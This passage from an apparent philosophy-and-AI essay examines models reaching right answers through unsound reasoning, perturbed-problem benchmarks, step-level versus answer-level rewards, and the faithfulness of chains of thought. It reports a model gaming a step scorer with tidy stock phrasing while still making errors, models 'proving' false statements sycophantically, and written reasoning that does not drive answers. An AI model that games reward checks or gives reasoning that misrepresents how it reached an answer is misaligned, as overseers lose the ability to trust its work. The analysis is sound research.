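The warehouse sent 48 boxes, and the manufacturer had switched to boxes of 20, but the model had neither piece of information. The true total is 48 × 20, which is also 960.

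Suppose the model earns one point if a reviewer with the same documents approves every step, and another if the answer matches a count of the tablets. The reviewer has no reason to doubt the note or the catalogue, and the answer matches the count, so the model earns both points. The table compares this delivery with three others that have identical paperwork.

| Boxes sent | Tablets per box | True total | Model's answer | Steps | Answer | Reward |
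|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 24 | 960 | 960 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 48 | 24 | 1,152 | 960 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 40 | 20 | 800 | 960 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 48 | 20 | 960 | 960 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The last row, where the model is right by luck, gets the same reward as the first, where both documents are correct. Weighting the two scores differently or giving a reward only when both are perfect would not help, because the two rows have the same scores.

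The developers could instead have a reviewer open the boxes and reject any solution with a false premise. That would catch this case, but it would take more work and would still reward the doctor who diagnosed virus X. It would also penalise harmless mistakes. Ted Warfield imagined a speaker who counts 53 people in the room and concludes that his 100 handouts will be enough. He counted one person twice, so his premise is false, but he still seems to know that he has enough.

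A veritist might not worry about the pharmacy. Training reinforces the model's habit of trusting delivery notes and catalogues, but if those documents are often wrong, the model will lose points on deliveries like the two in the middle rows. Two errors in a multiplication rarely cancel exactly, so the model should seldom be rewarded for a lucky answer.

Errors are more likely to cancel out when there are only two possible answers. Suppose a model reaches a yes-or-no answer in twenty steps, and each step has an independent 5% chance of containing a plausible error that reverses the answer. An even number of errors leaves the answer right, so the chance of a right answer is (1 + 0.9²⁰)/2, or about 56%. The chance of no errors is about 36%, as in the earlier calculation for a twenty-step argument. In the remaining 20% of cases, the answer is right only because errors cancelled, and these cases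 make up more than a third of all the right answers. If the reviewer finds every error plausible, the model earns full marks for all of them.

### Altering the problem so that the old answer is wrong

A developer can check for sensitivity without reading the model's reasoning steps, by changing the situation so that the old answer is wrong and seeing whether the model still gives it.

The sensitivity condition needs some adjustment in mathematics. A pupil who reduces 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the sixes has a belief that could not have been false, so it counts as sensitive trivially. It is more useful to test his method on another fraction, such as 12/24, where crossing out the shared digit also gives 1/4 but the correct answer is 1/2.

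The developer also has to choose what to alter. The pharmacy model would pass a test that altered its documents, because it would have changed its answer if the delivery note had listed 45 boxes. It would fail only if someone changed the number of boxes but not the note, as would any model with no other information. Altered problems can therefore identify a model that ignores the question, but not one that reasons well from false information. This limitation matters less in mathematics, where the question usually contains all the information needed.

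Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) ran a test of this kind in *MATH-Perturb*, using 279 problems from the hardest level of MATH, a widely used set of school competition problems. Twelve PhD students wrote two variants of each problem, changing the wording as little as possible while making sure that the answer changed. The original method still works on the simple variant but not on the hard one. The researchers tested 18 language models without letting them run code. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of the models.

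| Model | Original | Simple variant | Hard variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 |

A model that had only memorised answers would fail both variants. The small differences between the first two columns suggest that these models mostly weren't doing that. The larger drop on the hard variants fits a subtler problem, in which a model remembers a *method* and applies it where it no longer works.

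In one original problem, three of ten people at a round table are chosen at random to give a presentation, and the probability that they are sitting next to each other is 1/12. In the hard variant, the three present in a particular order, and the first and third presenters must both sit next to the second, which makes the answer 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got this variant right in half of 20 attempts, and in some of its mistakes it reduced the new condition to the old one and answered 1/12. After manually inspecting 20 errors, Huang and colleagues estimated that memorisation caused 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's.

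These percentages come from only a few cases, and the models date from 2024 and early 2025. The drop in accuracy is also hard to interpret, because the students deliberately made the hard variants more difficult. A model could fail them just because it was not good enough at maths.

*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) largely avoided this problem by making the altered questions easier. One well-known riddle asks how a cowboy can arrive in town on Friday, spend three days there and still leave on Friday. The answer is that Friday is his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so there is no trick. The researchers wrote 30 such pairs and gave them to 100 people and nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models answered 84.9% of the original riddles correctly but only 50.7% of the altered ones. People did better on the altered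 riddles, answering 80.5% of them correctly compared with 50.5% of the originals.

The better a model remembered a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. This is close to what Nozick had in mind, because the memory that produces the right answer would have produced the same answer even if that answer had been wrong. However, none of the models was using its extended reasoning mode, and Gemini 3.1 Pro usually noticed that the altered riddle no longer contained the trick.

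Written reasoning seems to help. In *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) selected school maths problems that small open models could solve without writing out any reasoning, then changed one number in each. The largest model still gave the old answer to 32% of the English problems with no written reasoning, and to 20% when it could reason first. Both figures are upper bounds on how often it wrongly repeated the old answer, because about a tenth of the edits did not change the correct answer.

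Liu and colleagues also reworded the problems without changing their answers, to see whether the models still solved them. This corresponds to another of Nozick's conditions, that a person who knows something would still believe it if circumstances were slightly different and it were still true. With written reasoning, the largest model solved 99% of the reworded English problems. A developer needs both tests, because a model that changed its answer whenever the wording changed would do well on the first test and badly on this one.

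A model may also return to an old answer after finding the new one. *ReverseMath* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) rewrote problems so that the original answer became part of the question and one of the original numbers became the answer. In one case the new answer was −1. The model found it, then reasoned that a number of feet can't be negative and changed its answer to 20, the answer to the original problem. This was rare. Across 20 open models, the old answer came back in 0.2% to 2.9% of cases on the fully rewritten problem sets. The rate tended to be higher on older sets, which were more likely to have appeared in the models' training data.

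*BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) came closest to testing sensitivity literally. It rewrote 504 problems from 2025 competitions as plausible but false statements and asked ten models to prove them. GPT-5 did best, but it produced a "proof" for 29.0% of the false statements, while DeepSeek-V3.1 did so for 70.2%. GPT-5's word alone was therefore a weak reason to believe a theorem. Among problems that required a proof, GPT-5 made this error less often when it could solve the original (21.5%) than when it could not (47.7%). Some of these failures may reflect sycophancy, since the prompt presented the statement as true.

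Testing a model on altered problems can't settle how it reached its answer. According to *Load-Bearing Context* (2026), which used altered puzzles from a linguistics competition, an answer that contradicts the new text might come from a memorised solution or from assumptions carried over from more familiar languages. A correct answer is also inconclusive, because a model that has memorised the old items and also learned to reason will look as if it only reasons, according to *Reasoning or Memorization* (2026), a study of Chinese riddles.

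Developers can also train models on altered problems, which makes recall less effective. Zhao and colleagues trained four small models by rewarding correct answers to 1,000 school maths problems and a reversed version of each. For comparison, they trained the same models on each original problem twice. Training with the reversed problems gave better results in most of the 24 comparisons, though usually by less than three percentage points. The reward still depended only on answers, so a developer can make a model somewhat more sensitive to the question without judging its reasoning steps.

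## How often right answers come from bad reasoning, and what rewarding steps changes

To learn what went wrong in a model's reasoning, someone has to read solutions with right answers and look for mistakes, because altered problems can't show this. Mang and colleagues did this for Qwen3-4B, a small open model that they had trained with rewards for correct final answers only. They collected four solutions to each of 170 competition problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger model from Google, drafted a list of ways a solution could go wrong and still end with the right answer. Four doctoral students then checked the solutions by hand and revised the list.

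In a related check, human annotators judged about 400 of the model's right answers and found unsound reasoning behind 38% of them.

### Six ways to be right despite a mistake

The annotators sorted the faults into six types. One solution can contain more than one type.

| Type | Count | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected conditions | 34 | The model divides by *x* without checking that *x* is not zero. The true solution is *x* = 2, so no harm results. |
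| Numerical coincidence | 22 | The model finds a probability of 9/20 instead of 7/22. The problem asks for numerator plus denominator, which is 29 either way. |
| Overgeneralisation | 21 | The model checks *n* = 1, 2 and 3, then claims without proof that the rule holds for every *n*. It does. |
| Miracle steps | 21 | The model derives *x* = −827 from a wrong equation, then writes *x* = 73, which is correct. |
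| Unverified assumptions | 18 | The model assumes that the largest possible triangle is equilateral. In this problem it is. |
| Outcome irrelevance | 15 | The model finds *x* = −5 instead of 5, but the problem asks only for the absolute value. |

A model that gets 9/20 has solved the problem wrongly, and the two sums agree by luck, just as William's coin happened to land on tails.

None of the six types is strictly a Gettier case, because Smith reasoned without fault and these solutions all contain a fault. But neglected conditions, unverified assumptions and overgeneralisation, which together make up 73 of the 131 cases, are close. In each, the model relies on something plausible that it has not established and that happens to be true. For example, dividing by *x* is harmless in most problems, and the largest or smallest shape is often the symmetrical one. The model is more like the driver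 among the barn façades than like Smith, because its assumption is true here but would be false in a neighbouring problem, where the model would still make it.

How serious these faults are depends on the standard. A mathematician rejects a check of three values of *n* as a proof because it doesn't prove the claim for the others. Outside mathematics, a large and varied sample of cases can justify a general belief.

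Mang and colleagues' category of outcome irrelevance covers two situations that philosophers would separate. In the first, the error doesn't affect the answer. A sign error does no harm when only the absolute value matters, just as Warfield's speaker still knew that he had enough handouts after counting one person twice. In the second, two errors cancel, for example when two miscalculated numbers add up to the correct total. The pharmacy delivery has the same structure, except that the pharmacy model had good grounds for both of its false premises.

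Their case study shows why the distinction matters. A process reflects a point in the *x*-axis, moves it up by 2, and reflects it in the *y*-axis. After six rounds the point is at (−7, −1), and the problem asks where it started. The model tried to undo all six rounds, but it mistook each of the three operations for a whole round and so undid only two. It still gave the right answer, (−7, −1), because every two rounds return a point to where it started, which the model had not noticed.

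A second version of the model, trained with rewards for its reasoning, did prove that two rounds cancel out and correctly concluded that six do as well. It then added an unnecessary check, writing (7, 1) instead of (7, 3). Both solutions count as false positives in the study. On the view that an answer must be right because of its reasoning, only the first solution fails, since the error in the second did not contribute to the answer.

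### Right answers without any working

In a miracle step, the written reasoning doesn't lead to the answer, so the answer must come from somewhere else. To find out where, Mang and colleagues had the model answer each problem without writing any reasoning and collected 64 of its most probable answers. The right answer was among the 64 for 33% to 73% of the problems, depending on the problem set. It was among them for 83% of the problems on which the model had written a miracle step, compared with 63% of those on which it had made other kinds of mistake.

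They think memory probably explains part of this. The model may have seen the problem and its answer in its training text, failed to reconstruct a derivation, and jumped to the answer it remembered. Guessing is a poor explanation because some of the problems came from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, and 64 random guesses would include the right one only 6.4% of the time.

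A list of 64 candidates is a generous test of memory. For a problem whose answer is 809, the list also contained 807, 808 and 810, which looks more like a rough idea of the answer's size than a memory of it. The researchers acknowledge that they found a correlation and have not shown that memory causes miracle steps.

If the model did remember the answer, a reliabilist would want to know how often its memory is right. Rewarding correct answers can reinforce jumping to an answer, as it reinforced recall in the two-route example.

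### Stronger models

Mang and colleagues then tested four leading models of 2025 on 32 problems that the small model had answered correctly at least once in 32 attempts, but never with sound reasoning. Each of the four answered each problem once, and human annotators read the solutions.

| Model | Right answers (of 32) | Unsound among them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 29 | 4 (14%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27 | 8 (30%) |
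| Claude Sonnet 4 | 26 | 11 (42%) |
| o4-mini | 25 | 12 (48%) |

These percentages are not estimates of how often the models reason badly in general, because the researchers picked problems on which a small model had already produced false positives. Some of the faults were minor by everyday standards. On one problem, GPT-5 simplified an equation without considering that a denominator might be zero. On another, Gemini and Claude found a repeating pattern by listing cases and used it without proving that it continued. The annotators had trouble judging o4-mini because it wrote little, and a solution that leaves out a step may look worse than the reasoning behind it. All four models are now more than a year old, and the study gives no rates for their successors.

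The ranking suggests that better models make fewer such mistakes. Someone who cares only about truth can also take some comfort, since every model answered at least 25 of these awkward problems correctly.

### Many attempts at one problem

Developers often improve a model's results by having it attempt a problem many times. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether this also improves the reasoning. They generated up to 256 solutions per problem with open models from the Llama and Qwen2.5-Math families, then picked one using a reward model. Human annotators read the chosen solutions step by step, ignoring small slips that did not affect the answer, which made their standard more lenient than that of Mang and colleagues.

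More attempts generally produced more right answers, but the gap between the share of right answers and the share of right answers with sound reasoning remained at every number of attempts. Harder problem sets had a higher share of false positives, meaning right answers with unsound reasoning. On AIME problems, general-purpose Llama models produced more false positives than models specialised in mathematics. Even the smallest Qwen model, with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), had a lower false positive rate than a Llama model with 70 billion, because the Llama model more often skipped steps or made logical errors.

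Researchers also report pass@*N*, the chance that at least one of *N* attempts is right. False positives inflate this measure more than others. In an invented example, a model has a 0.1% chance of a sound solution on each attempt at a hard problem, and a 2% chance of reaching the right answer through bad reasoning. The chance of at least one right answer in 64 attempts is 1 − 0.979⁶⁴, or about 74%. The chance of at least one sound solution is 1 − 0.999⁶⁴, or about 6%. A reader who saw only the 74% figure would think the model could usually solve the problem if someone picked out its best attempt.

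Bad reasoning behind correct answers matters even to a developer who values only accuracy, because developers often train new models on generated solutions, keeping only those with correct answers. Wang and colleagues argue that this puts solutions with correct answers but bad reasoning into the training data, where they teach a model particular answers instead of how to find them. Their study did not measure whether such models do worse on new problems, and it did not include the models that write long chains of thought before answering.

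### Early experiments on rewarding steps

In their 2022 comparison on school maths problems, Uesato and colleagues found that supervising final answers (outcome supervision) and supervising reasoning steps (process supervision) led to similar numbers of wrong answers, but outcome supervision needed fewer labels. Their best systems cut the share of wrong final answers from 16.8%, the best earlier result, to 12.7%. Among solutions with the right answer, they cut the share with faulty reasoning from 14.0% to 3.4%. This reduction in faulty reasoning required either feedback on the steps or a reward model that had learned to imitate such feedback.

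Both sides can use these results. A veritist who wanted correct answers to school problems would have chosen the cheaper outcome labels, while someone who wanted reasons readers could rely on would have paid for step labels.

A year later, Lightman and colleagues found that training on step labels had an advantage in accuracy as well. They generated up to 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems from the MATH dataset and had a reward model choose one solution per problem. The model trained on step labels chose a solution with the right answer for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for the model trained on outcomes. The two models were trained on different sets of solutions, however, which may explain part of the gap.

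### Whether a total can replace step scores

The mathematical paper *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* offers a reason to doubt that step labels are worth their price. Its main theorem concerns how much data a learner needs. Suppose a dataset gives only the total reward *R* for each solution τ. The learner can look for a rule *r* for scoring individual steps whose scores add up to the known totals as closely as possible:

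r̂ = argmin Σ (*r*(τ) − *R*)²,

where the sum runs over all solutions in the data and *r*(τ) adds up the rule's scores for the steps of τ. The learner can then use r̂ as if someone had supplied the step scores. The theorem limits the resulting error. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's estimate of how well any policy π performs (a policy is a way of choosing steps) is off by at most a constant times

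*H*^(3/2) √(*C* log(|𝓡|/δ) / |*D*|).

Here *H* is the number of steps in a solution, |*D*| is the number of solutions in the data, |𝓡| is the number of scoring rules considered, and *C* measures how well the data cover the steps that π takes. Quadrupling the number of solutions halves the error. If solutions become twice as long and *C* stays the same, the learner needs about eight times as many solutions for the same error. The researchers conclude that outcome supervision is no harder than process supervision, apart from moderate factors like these.

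The proof relies on the same step appearing in many solutions. A scoring rule might give an early step too much credit and a later one too little, and still get the right total for solutions that contain both. But the error shows up in the totals of solutions that combine the early step with a different ending.

The result depends on two assumptions that make it less useful to a developer with an answer key. The first is that the total *R* is the sum of the true rewards for the steps, not just a mark for the final answer. The theorem therefore shows that a learner can recover step scores from totals that reflect the quality of every step. It doesn't show that a learner can recover them from right answers alone.

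The second assumption is about coverage, measured by *C*, the largest ratio between how often π takes a step from some state and how often that step appears in the data. Suppose every solution has 20 steps with two options each, and the choices in the data are random. Then π takes any option at most twice as often as it appears in the data, so *C* is at most 2. Whole solutions are much harder to cover, because random choices produce any given solution with a probability of less than one in a million. The theorem is impressive because it only requires the data to cover individual steps.

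But this requires different solutions to pass through the same states. When a language model writes text, its state includes everything it has written so far, so two solutions that differ in an early word never reach the same state afterward, and the last state contains the entire solution. In discussing a method that learns from people's preferences, the researchers acknowledge that the milder requirement becomes the demanding one for text generated token by token. The theorem may apply better to a robot or a game than to a written argument.

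### Step scores made from outcomes

A second theorem in the paper explains how developers can make step scores without asking anyone to judge a step. They have a model continue from a given point many times and count how often it reaches the right answer. The *advantage* of a step is

*A*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *V*(*s*),

where *V*(*s*) is the chance of success from the current point and *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the chance after taking step *a*. If 60 of 100 continuations succeed before the step and 45 of 100 succeed after it, the step has an advantage of −0.15. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* contains a proof that a learner who maximises advantages finds the same best policy as one who maximises the true reward. The changes at each step add up to the total change, so nothing is gained or lost on the way. Using *Q* alone has no such guarantee and can lead to a worse policy.

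A score of this kind is close to process reliabilism applied to single steps. It measures whether a step tends to lead to right answers, without anyone judging whether the step is a good reason. Because it depends on final answers, it can reward bad reasoning that reaches the right one. For example, once a model has crossed out the sixes in 16/64 and written 1/4, nearly every continuation ends with the right answer, so the step scores well even though a reviewer would reject it at once.

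### When the scorer becomes the target

Reward models that score steps make mistakes, whether they learned from human labels or from estimates made from outcomes. Mang and colleagues tested three automatic ways of detecting false positives and compared their F1 scores. F1 combines the share of flagged solutions that are faulty with the share of faulty solutions that are flagged, and a perfect score is 1. An existing step-scoring model scored 0.38, a general model prompted with a list of the six types of fault scored 0.55, and their own reward model, which scored each solution against criteria for that particular problem, scored 0.69. Even so, 17.6% of the solutions to which their model gave full marks were unsound. Wang and colleagues likewise found that GPT-4o and two large open models did not detect false positives well.

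*VeriGate*, a paper from the University of Maryland, studies what happens when developers train a model on such scores. It uses GRPO, a common method in which a model attempts a problem several times and each attempt is rewarded relative to the group. If every attempt is wrong, the model learns nothing from the rewards because there is nothing to compare. This happens often on hard problems. A model with a 5% chance of success fails all of 8 attempts about 66% of the time. Before training, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters found no right answer to 46% of the training problems from MATH.

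Step scores can fill this gap because one wrong solution may contain better steps than another. The simplest approach uses the product of all the step scores as the reward instead of the answer check. The researchers' method uses step scores only when every attempt at a problem is wrong, and uses the answer check otherwise. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on three of their six test sets for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. AMC is a set of problems from the American Mathematics Competitions.

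| Reward | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 71.1 | 39.8 | 15.1 |
| Product of step scores only | 31.2 | 14.2 | 3.6 |
| Step scores only when every answer is wrong | 72.1 | 41.6 | 27.7 |

Training on the product of the step scores worked very badly for this model. On a set of hard problems, its step scores rose quickly while its answers hardly improved. It had learned to write in a style that scored well, with tidy numbered steps and stock phrases, but the steps still contained basic errors. The effect was much smaller for a model with 7 billion parameters, whose accuracy on MATH-500 was 61.0% instead of 61.7%.

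The researchers made their method harder to exploit by comparing steps with one another. They add each step's score to the scores of all the steps after it, then subtract the group average and divide by the spread. If a model learns a habit that raises the scores of all its attempts equally, the comparison cancels the gain. But a habit that appears in only some attempts still gives them a higher score than the rest.

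The paper reports average improvements of about 20% for the smaller model and 12% for the larger, but these are relative gains. Average accuracy rose by only about 3.0 and 1.6 percentage points. One of the larger model's biggest relative gains, 50% on AIME, came from solving three problems out of 30 instead of two. For the smaller model, a different method that rewarded only answers beat the paper's method on MATH-500, scoring 44.4%, and came within 1.3 points of it on average.

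The evidence that the reasoning itself improved is weaker still. A second scorer, Math-Shepherd, gave solutions an average of 0.03 for the model trained on the product of step scores and 0.14 for the model trained with the researchers' method. The two models had the same accuracy on these problems, under 2%, so they differ only in their Math-Shepherd scores. Math-Shepherd's developers built it from estimates of whether a step leads to a right answer, so a high score is not the same as a human finding the step reasonable.

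Step scorers also look worse on hard problems. On MATH-500, their scores agreed fairly well with whether the answer was right, but on harder sets many right answers received low scores. The researchers treat these low scores as mistakes. Some may be correct, though, because the solution reached the right answer through unsound reasoning, and Wang and colleagues found that such solutions become more common as problems get harder. Nobody can tell which low scores are mistakes without reading the solutions.

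When a wrong answer in mathematics gets a high score, the scorer must have missed an error, because a sound solution can't end in a wrong answer. The Maryland researchers could therefore use the answers to detect their scorer's mistakes. A developer in a field without an answer key would have seen only the rising scores. This is a serious problem for the view that checking an AI's reasons can replace checking its results, at least when a learned model does the checking.

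### Scoring a whole solution against a rubric

Mang and colleagues got a better result by scoring entire solutions. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a ten-point marking scheme for each training problem. The scheme had to accept any valid method and penalise specific faults, such as jumps between steps without a stated reason. Gemini then marked a large number of solutions, and the researchers trained a small reward model to predict its marks. They trained two copies of Qwen3-4B in the same way on about 9,000 problems, except that one received rewards for correct answers and the other received rewards from the reward model.

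Each copy had up to 1,024 attempts at each of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME. The copy trained on answers produced at least one solution that Gemini accepted as correct and sound for 26.7% of the problems, and the copy trained on rubrics did so for 62.6%. If right answers count whatever the reasoning, the rates work out to 57.9% and 83.9%. Rewarding good reasoning led to more right answers too, so a veritist, who puts truth first, has a reason to use the rubrics even without valuing good reasoning for its own sake.

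A weakness of the comparison is that Gemini wrote the rubrics, supplied the marks for training and judged the final solutions, so the second copy may have learned to write solutions that Gemini in particular accepts. The researchers checked Gemini against human annotators, who agreed with it on 88% of solutions. It accepted about 3% of the solutions that the annotators considered unsound. At that rate, if a model reaches a right answer by bad reasoning 100 times, and Gemini's mistakes are independent, there is a 95% chance that Gemini will accept at least one of those solutions. These mistakes probably did not favour the rubrics, because Gemini made eight of the nine on the copy trained on answers.

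Human labelers found unsound reasoning in 37.7% of right answers from the copy trained on answers and 33.5% of those from the copy trained on rubrics. With roughly 400 to 460 solutions from each copy, that four-point difference could easily be chance. Rewarding the reasoning made the model better at finding a sound solution at least once in many attempts, but about a third of its right answers still came from unsound reasoning.

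The kinds of fault did change. In Gemini's counts, miracle steps fell from 175 to 50 and neglected conditions from 232 to 113, while outcome irrelevance rose from 67 to 118. The researchers attribute the rise to longer solutions, which leave more room for small slips like the one in the unnecessary check. Someone who wants answers to be right because of their reasoning can count this shift as progress, since a miracle step breaks the link between the reasoning and the answer and a harmless slip does not. However, the counts leave out solutions to which Gemini gave full marks, so they exclude any false positives it failed to detect.

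### Step rewards in small models

Other experiments have given mixed results. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, trained a Qwen model with only half a billion parameters on GSM8K under several rewards. The process reward was the proportion of the model's steps that matched the calculations in a reference solution, with a penalty for much longer solutions. The outcome reward was 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise. They also tested mixtures of the two.

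| Reward | Right answers on the full test set | Valid reasoning on 45 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Steps only | 63.7% | 22% |
| 90% steps, 10% answer | 61.1% | 60% |
| Half steps, half answer | 57.4% | not reported |
| 10% steps, 90% answer | 49.3% | not reported |
| Answer only | 53.8% | 40% |

The step reward produced the most right answers and the least valid reasoning. The paper's abstract claims the opposite about the reasoning, but in the detailed results, the model trained on steps wrote long, repetitive solutions that often contradicted themselves. It even had a lower proportion of steps that matched the reference (64%) than the model trained on answers (77%).

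Part of the explanation is that the "process reward" compares intermediate numbers with a key and does not check whether one step gives a reason for the next. It is in effect outcome supervision applied to intermediate results as well, so it should not be expected to produce an argument that a reviewer would endorse. It helps with accuracy, presumably because partial successes give a weak model more to learn from. In one problem about how much paper is needed to go round a room, the models trained on steps added up the lengths of the sides, while the one trained on answers calculated the floor area. The researchers ran each condition only once, and the validity figures are based on 45 problems, so the ranking could change with another run.

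Amjith, Dusad and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?*, briefly tried having another model give partial credit for steps. The resulting model solved 31% of problems, compared with 34% with a simple reward for the final answer, and they dropped the idea. A three-point gap in such a small experiment is weak evidence against partial credit.

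Their main experiment is more interesting for the truth-first view. They rewarded only final answers, but started some of the training solutions with a deliberate mistake that the model had to overcome. On 100 test problems that began with such a mistake, this model got 24% right, compared with 19% for one trained on ordinary problems and 20% for the untrained model. Both trained models got 41% right on normal problems. The differences are again small, but they suggest that a developer can encourage a model to check its reasoning without scoring the checks, by changing the situations in which it earns rewards for being right.

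### Evidence from outside mathematics

All these experiments used maths problems with known answers, so they don't cover cases like the failed forecast, where sound reasoning leads to a false conclusion. They are also unlikely to contain Gettier cases, because a model that reasons well from a maths question doesn't rely on outside evidence that could be false, such as a delivery note.

*Epistemic Regret Minimization* (Chang and Geng, 2026) studies reasoning about causes, where a right answer can easily rest on a mistaken idea. People who carry lighters get lung cancer more often, but taking away their lighters would not protect them, because smoking explains both the lighters and the cancer. A model might correctly predict that a man with a lighter is at higher risk, but through reasoning that treats the lighter as the cause. Rewarding the prediction would also reinforce that reasoning.

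Chang and Geng gave six models 1,360 scenarios and looked for answers that confused association with the effect of an intervention. The rate of such answers ranged from 0.9% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 17.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. They then gave the models feedback on these failures, either on the outcome alone or on the reasoning, for example criticising a model for overlooking a common cause. GPT-4 Turbo corrected 31% of its failures after feedback on the outcome and 91% after criticism of its reasoning, and GPT-5.2 corrected 25% and 78%. Three of the other models already corrected about 90% after feedback on the outcome and gained only 2 to 6 points from the criticism. Claude corrected fewer failures after criticism of its reasoning than after feedback on the outcome, though on only 12 cases.

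Feedback on reasons thus helped most with models that held on to a wrong answer. The models received this feedback within a single conversation, so the experiment did not test training. The researchers also used the correct answers to select the failures. Elsewhere they found that criticism in an authoritative tone made some weaker models worse overall. A developer without an answer key would not know when to criticise, and could lead a model to abandon a right answer.

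They also prove a theorem about rewards. Suppose a hidden factor causes both *X* and *Y*, and *X* has no effect on *Y*. A learner rewarded only on the observed values of *X* and *Y* has no reason to reject *X* as the cause of *Y*, because both explanations fit the data equally well. A learner that also records what happens to *Y* when someone deliberately changes *X* can eventually find the right explanation, under assumptions that include being able to make such changes.

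Chang and Geng present this as a limit on outcome rewards, but the second learner succeeds because it sees more outcomes. A veritist can reply that the first learner's questions were too narrow, and that asking what happens after people give up their lighters would have exposed the mistake without anyone reading its reasons. This reply works where someone can run the experiment, but trials in medicine and public policy are often slow, expensive or unethical. Reading a model's reasoning and noticing that it leaves out smoking may then be the only way to find the error.

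## Whether the written reasons produce the answer

Reading a model's reasoning exposes the error behind an answer only if the model got the answer from that reasoning. A model could mention smoking in its explanation and still have relied on the lighter. Epistemologists would ask whether the answer is based on the written reasons, in the way that Miss Knowit's verdict, unlike Miss Not's, was based on the evidence. AI researchers ask a similar question when they measure the *faithfulness* of a chain of thought, which is how well it reflects what produced the answer.

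### Changing one step

On the causal account of basing, a belief is based on the reasons that actually produced or sustained it. The philosopher Marshall Swain proposed a looser, counterfactual account, on which a reason can also be the basis if it *would have* caused the belief had the actual cause been absent.

If a model recalls that 16/64 equals 1/4 but writes out the division anyway, the division is not a basis for its answer on the causal account. On Swain's account, it could still be one if the model would have reached 1/4 by dividing had it not remembered the answer. A researcher can test the causal claim by changing the written division and checking whether the answer changes. To test the counterfactual claim, the researcher has to keep the model from relying on memory, perhaps by asking about a fraction it has never seen.

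Most research on faithfulness changes the text. Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, give an exact definition for a very simple case. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, on sums such as 2 × 9 − 19. The arithmetic is modulo 97, so only the remainder after dividing by 97 counts, and −1 becomes 96. The network writes one step of working and then the answer:

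2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96.

A network reasons *stepwise* if it always answers with the correct result of the written step, even when that step is wrong for the question. It *skips the step* if it always gives the correct answer to the question, regardless of the written step. Both kinds of network give the same answer when the written step is right, so telling them apart requires inserting a wrong step, such as 30 − 19.

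| Written step | Stepwise network | Step-skipping network |
|---|---|---|
| 18 − 19 | 96 | 96 |
| 30 − 19 (altered) | 11 | 96 |

A reviewer who saw only the unaltered working would approve both networks, although one of them ignores what it writes. That network also does better when the line is altered, because it still gives the correct answer, 96. The test shows what an answer depends on, so a network can pass it by following a mistake to a wrong answer.

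Wang, Alazali and Zhong studied whether training produces networks that reason stepwise or networks that answer the question directly. If every training example is correct, both rules fit the data perfectly, but the networks learned to reason stepwise. The researchers suggest that training tends to produce the simpler rule, and working out 18 − 19 takes one operation while answering the question directly takes two.

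They then replaced the first number in the written step with a random one in some examples, keeping the correct final answer, and corrupted the question in others. Suppose 1% of the questions and 30% of the steps are wrong. The question then predicts the answer about 99% of the time and the step only about 70%, so a network that ignores the step makes fewer errors. The networks kept reasoning stepwise even after the question became the better predictor, until the steps were much less reliable. Beyond that threshold, they rapidly stopped using the steps.

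The corrupted steps with right answers resemble false positive solutions, and the experiment suggests that enough of those in the training data could teach a model to ignore its written steps. But the networks were tiny and learned by predicting the next token, not from rewards. When the researchers made the questions harder by adding an operation, the networks relied more on the written step.

### Easy and hard problems

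Difficulty has a similar effect in larger models. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took problems that a model had solved correctly in at least three steps, altered one step, deleted everything after it, and made the model continue from there. For example, they changed a number, swapped plus for minus, or inserted a confident claim that a wrong option was correct. The model could then follow the altered step to a wrong answer, point out the mistake and correct it, or reach the right answer without acknowledging the mistake.

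They ran this test more than 21,000 times on Gemma-2-9B, a small open model from Google. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice exam questions on many subjects, and BIG-Bench Hard is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

| Problems | Accuracy before any alteration | Followed the altered step to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| MMLU | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9% | 40.9% |

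On school maths, the model almost always got the right answer whatever the altered step said, so Jia and Mu call the chain of thought decorative there. On harder problems, the answer depended much more on the text. The same pattern appeared within MMLU, where the model followed the altered step in 7.5% of high-school psychology cases and 53.7% of global facts cases.

Only the school maths problems had altered numbers in this comparison, so Jia and Mu ran two more tests. The model went wrong in 6.5% of cases when they inserted misleading claims into school maths, and in 64.5% when they altered numbers in hard arithmetic. They attribute nearly all of the variation they could explain to the task and less than 1% to the kind of alteration. This may understate the effect of the alteration, because misleading claims caused errors in no more than about 24% of cases on the same kind of hard arithmetic.

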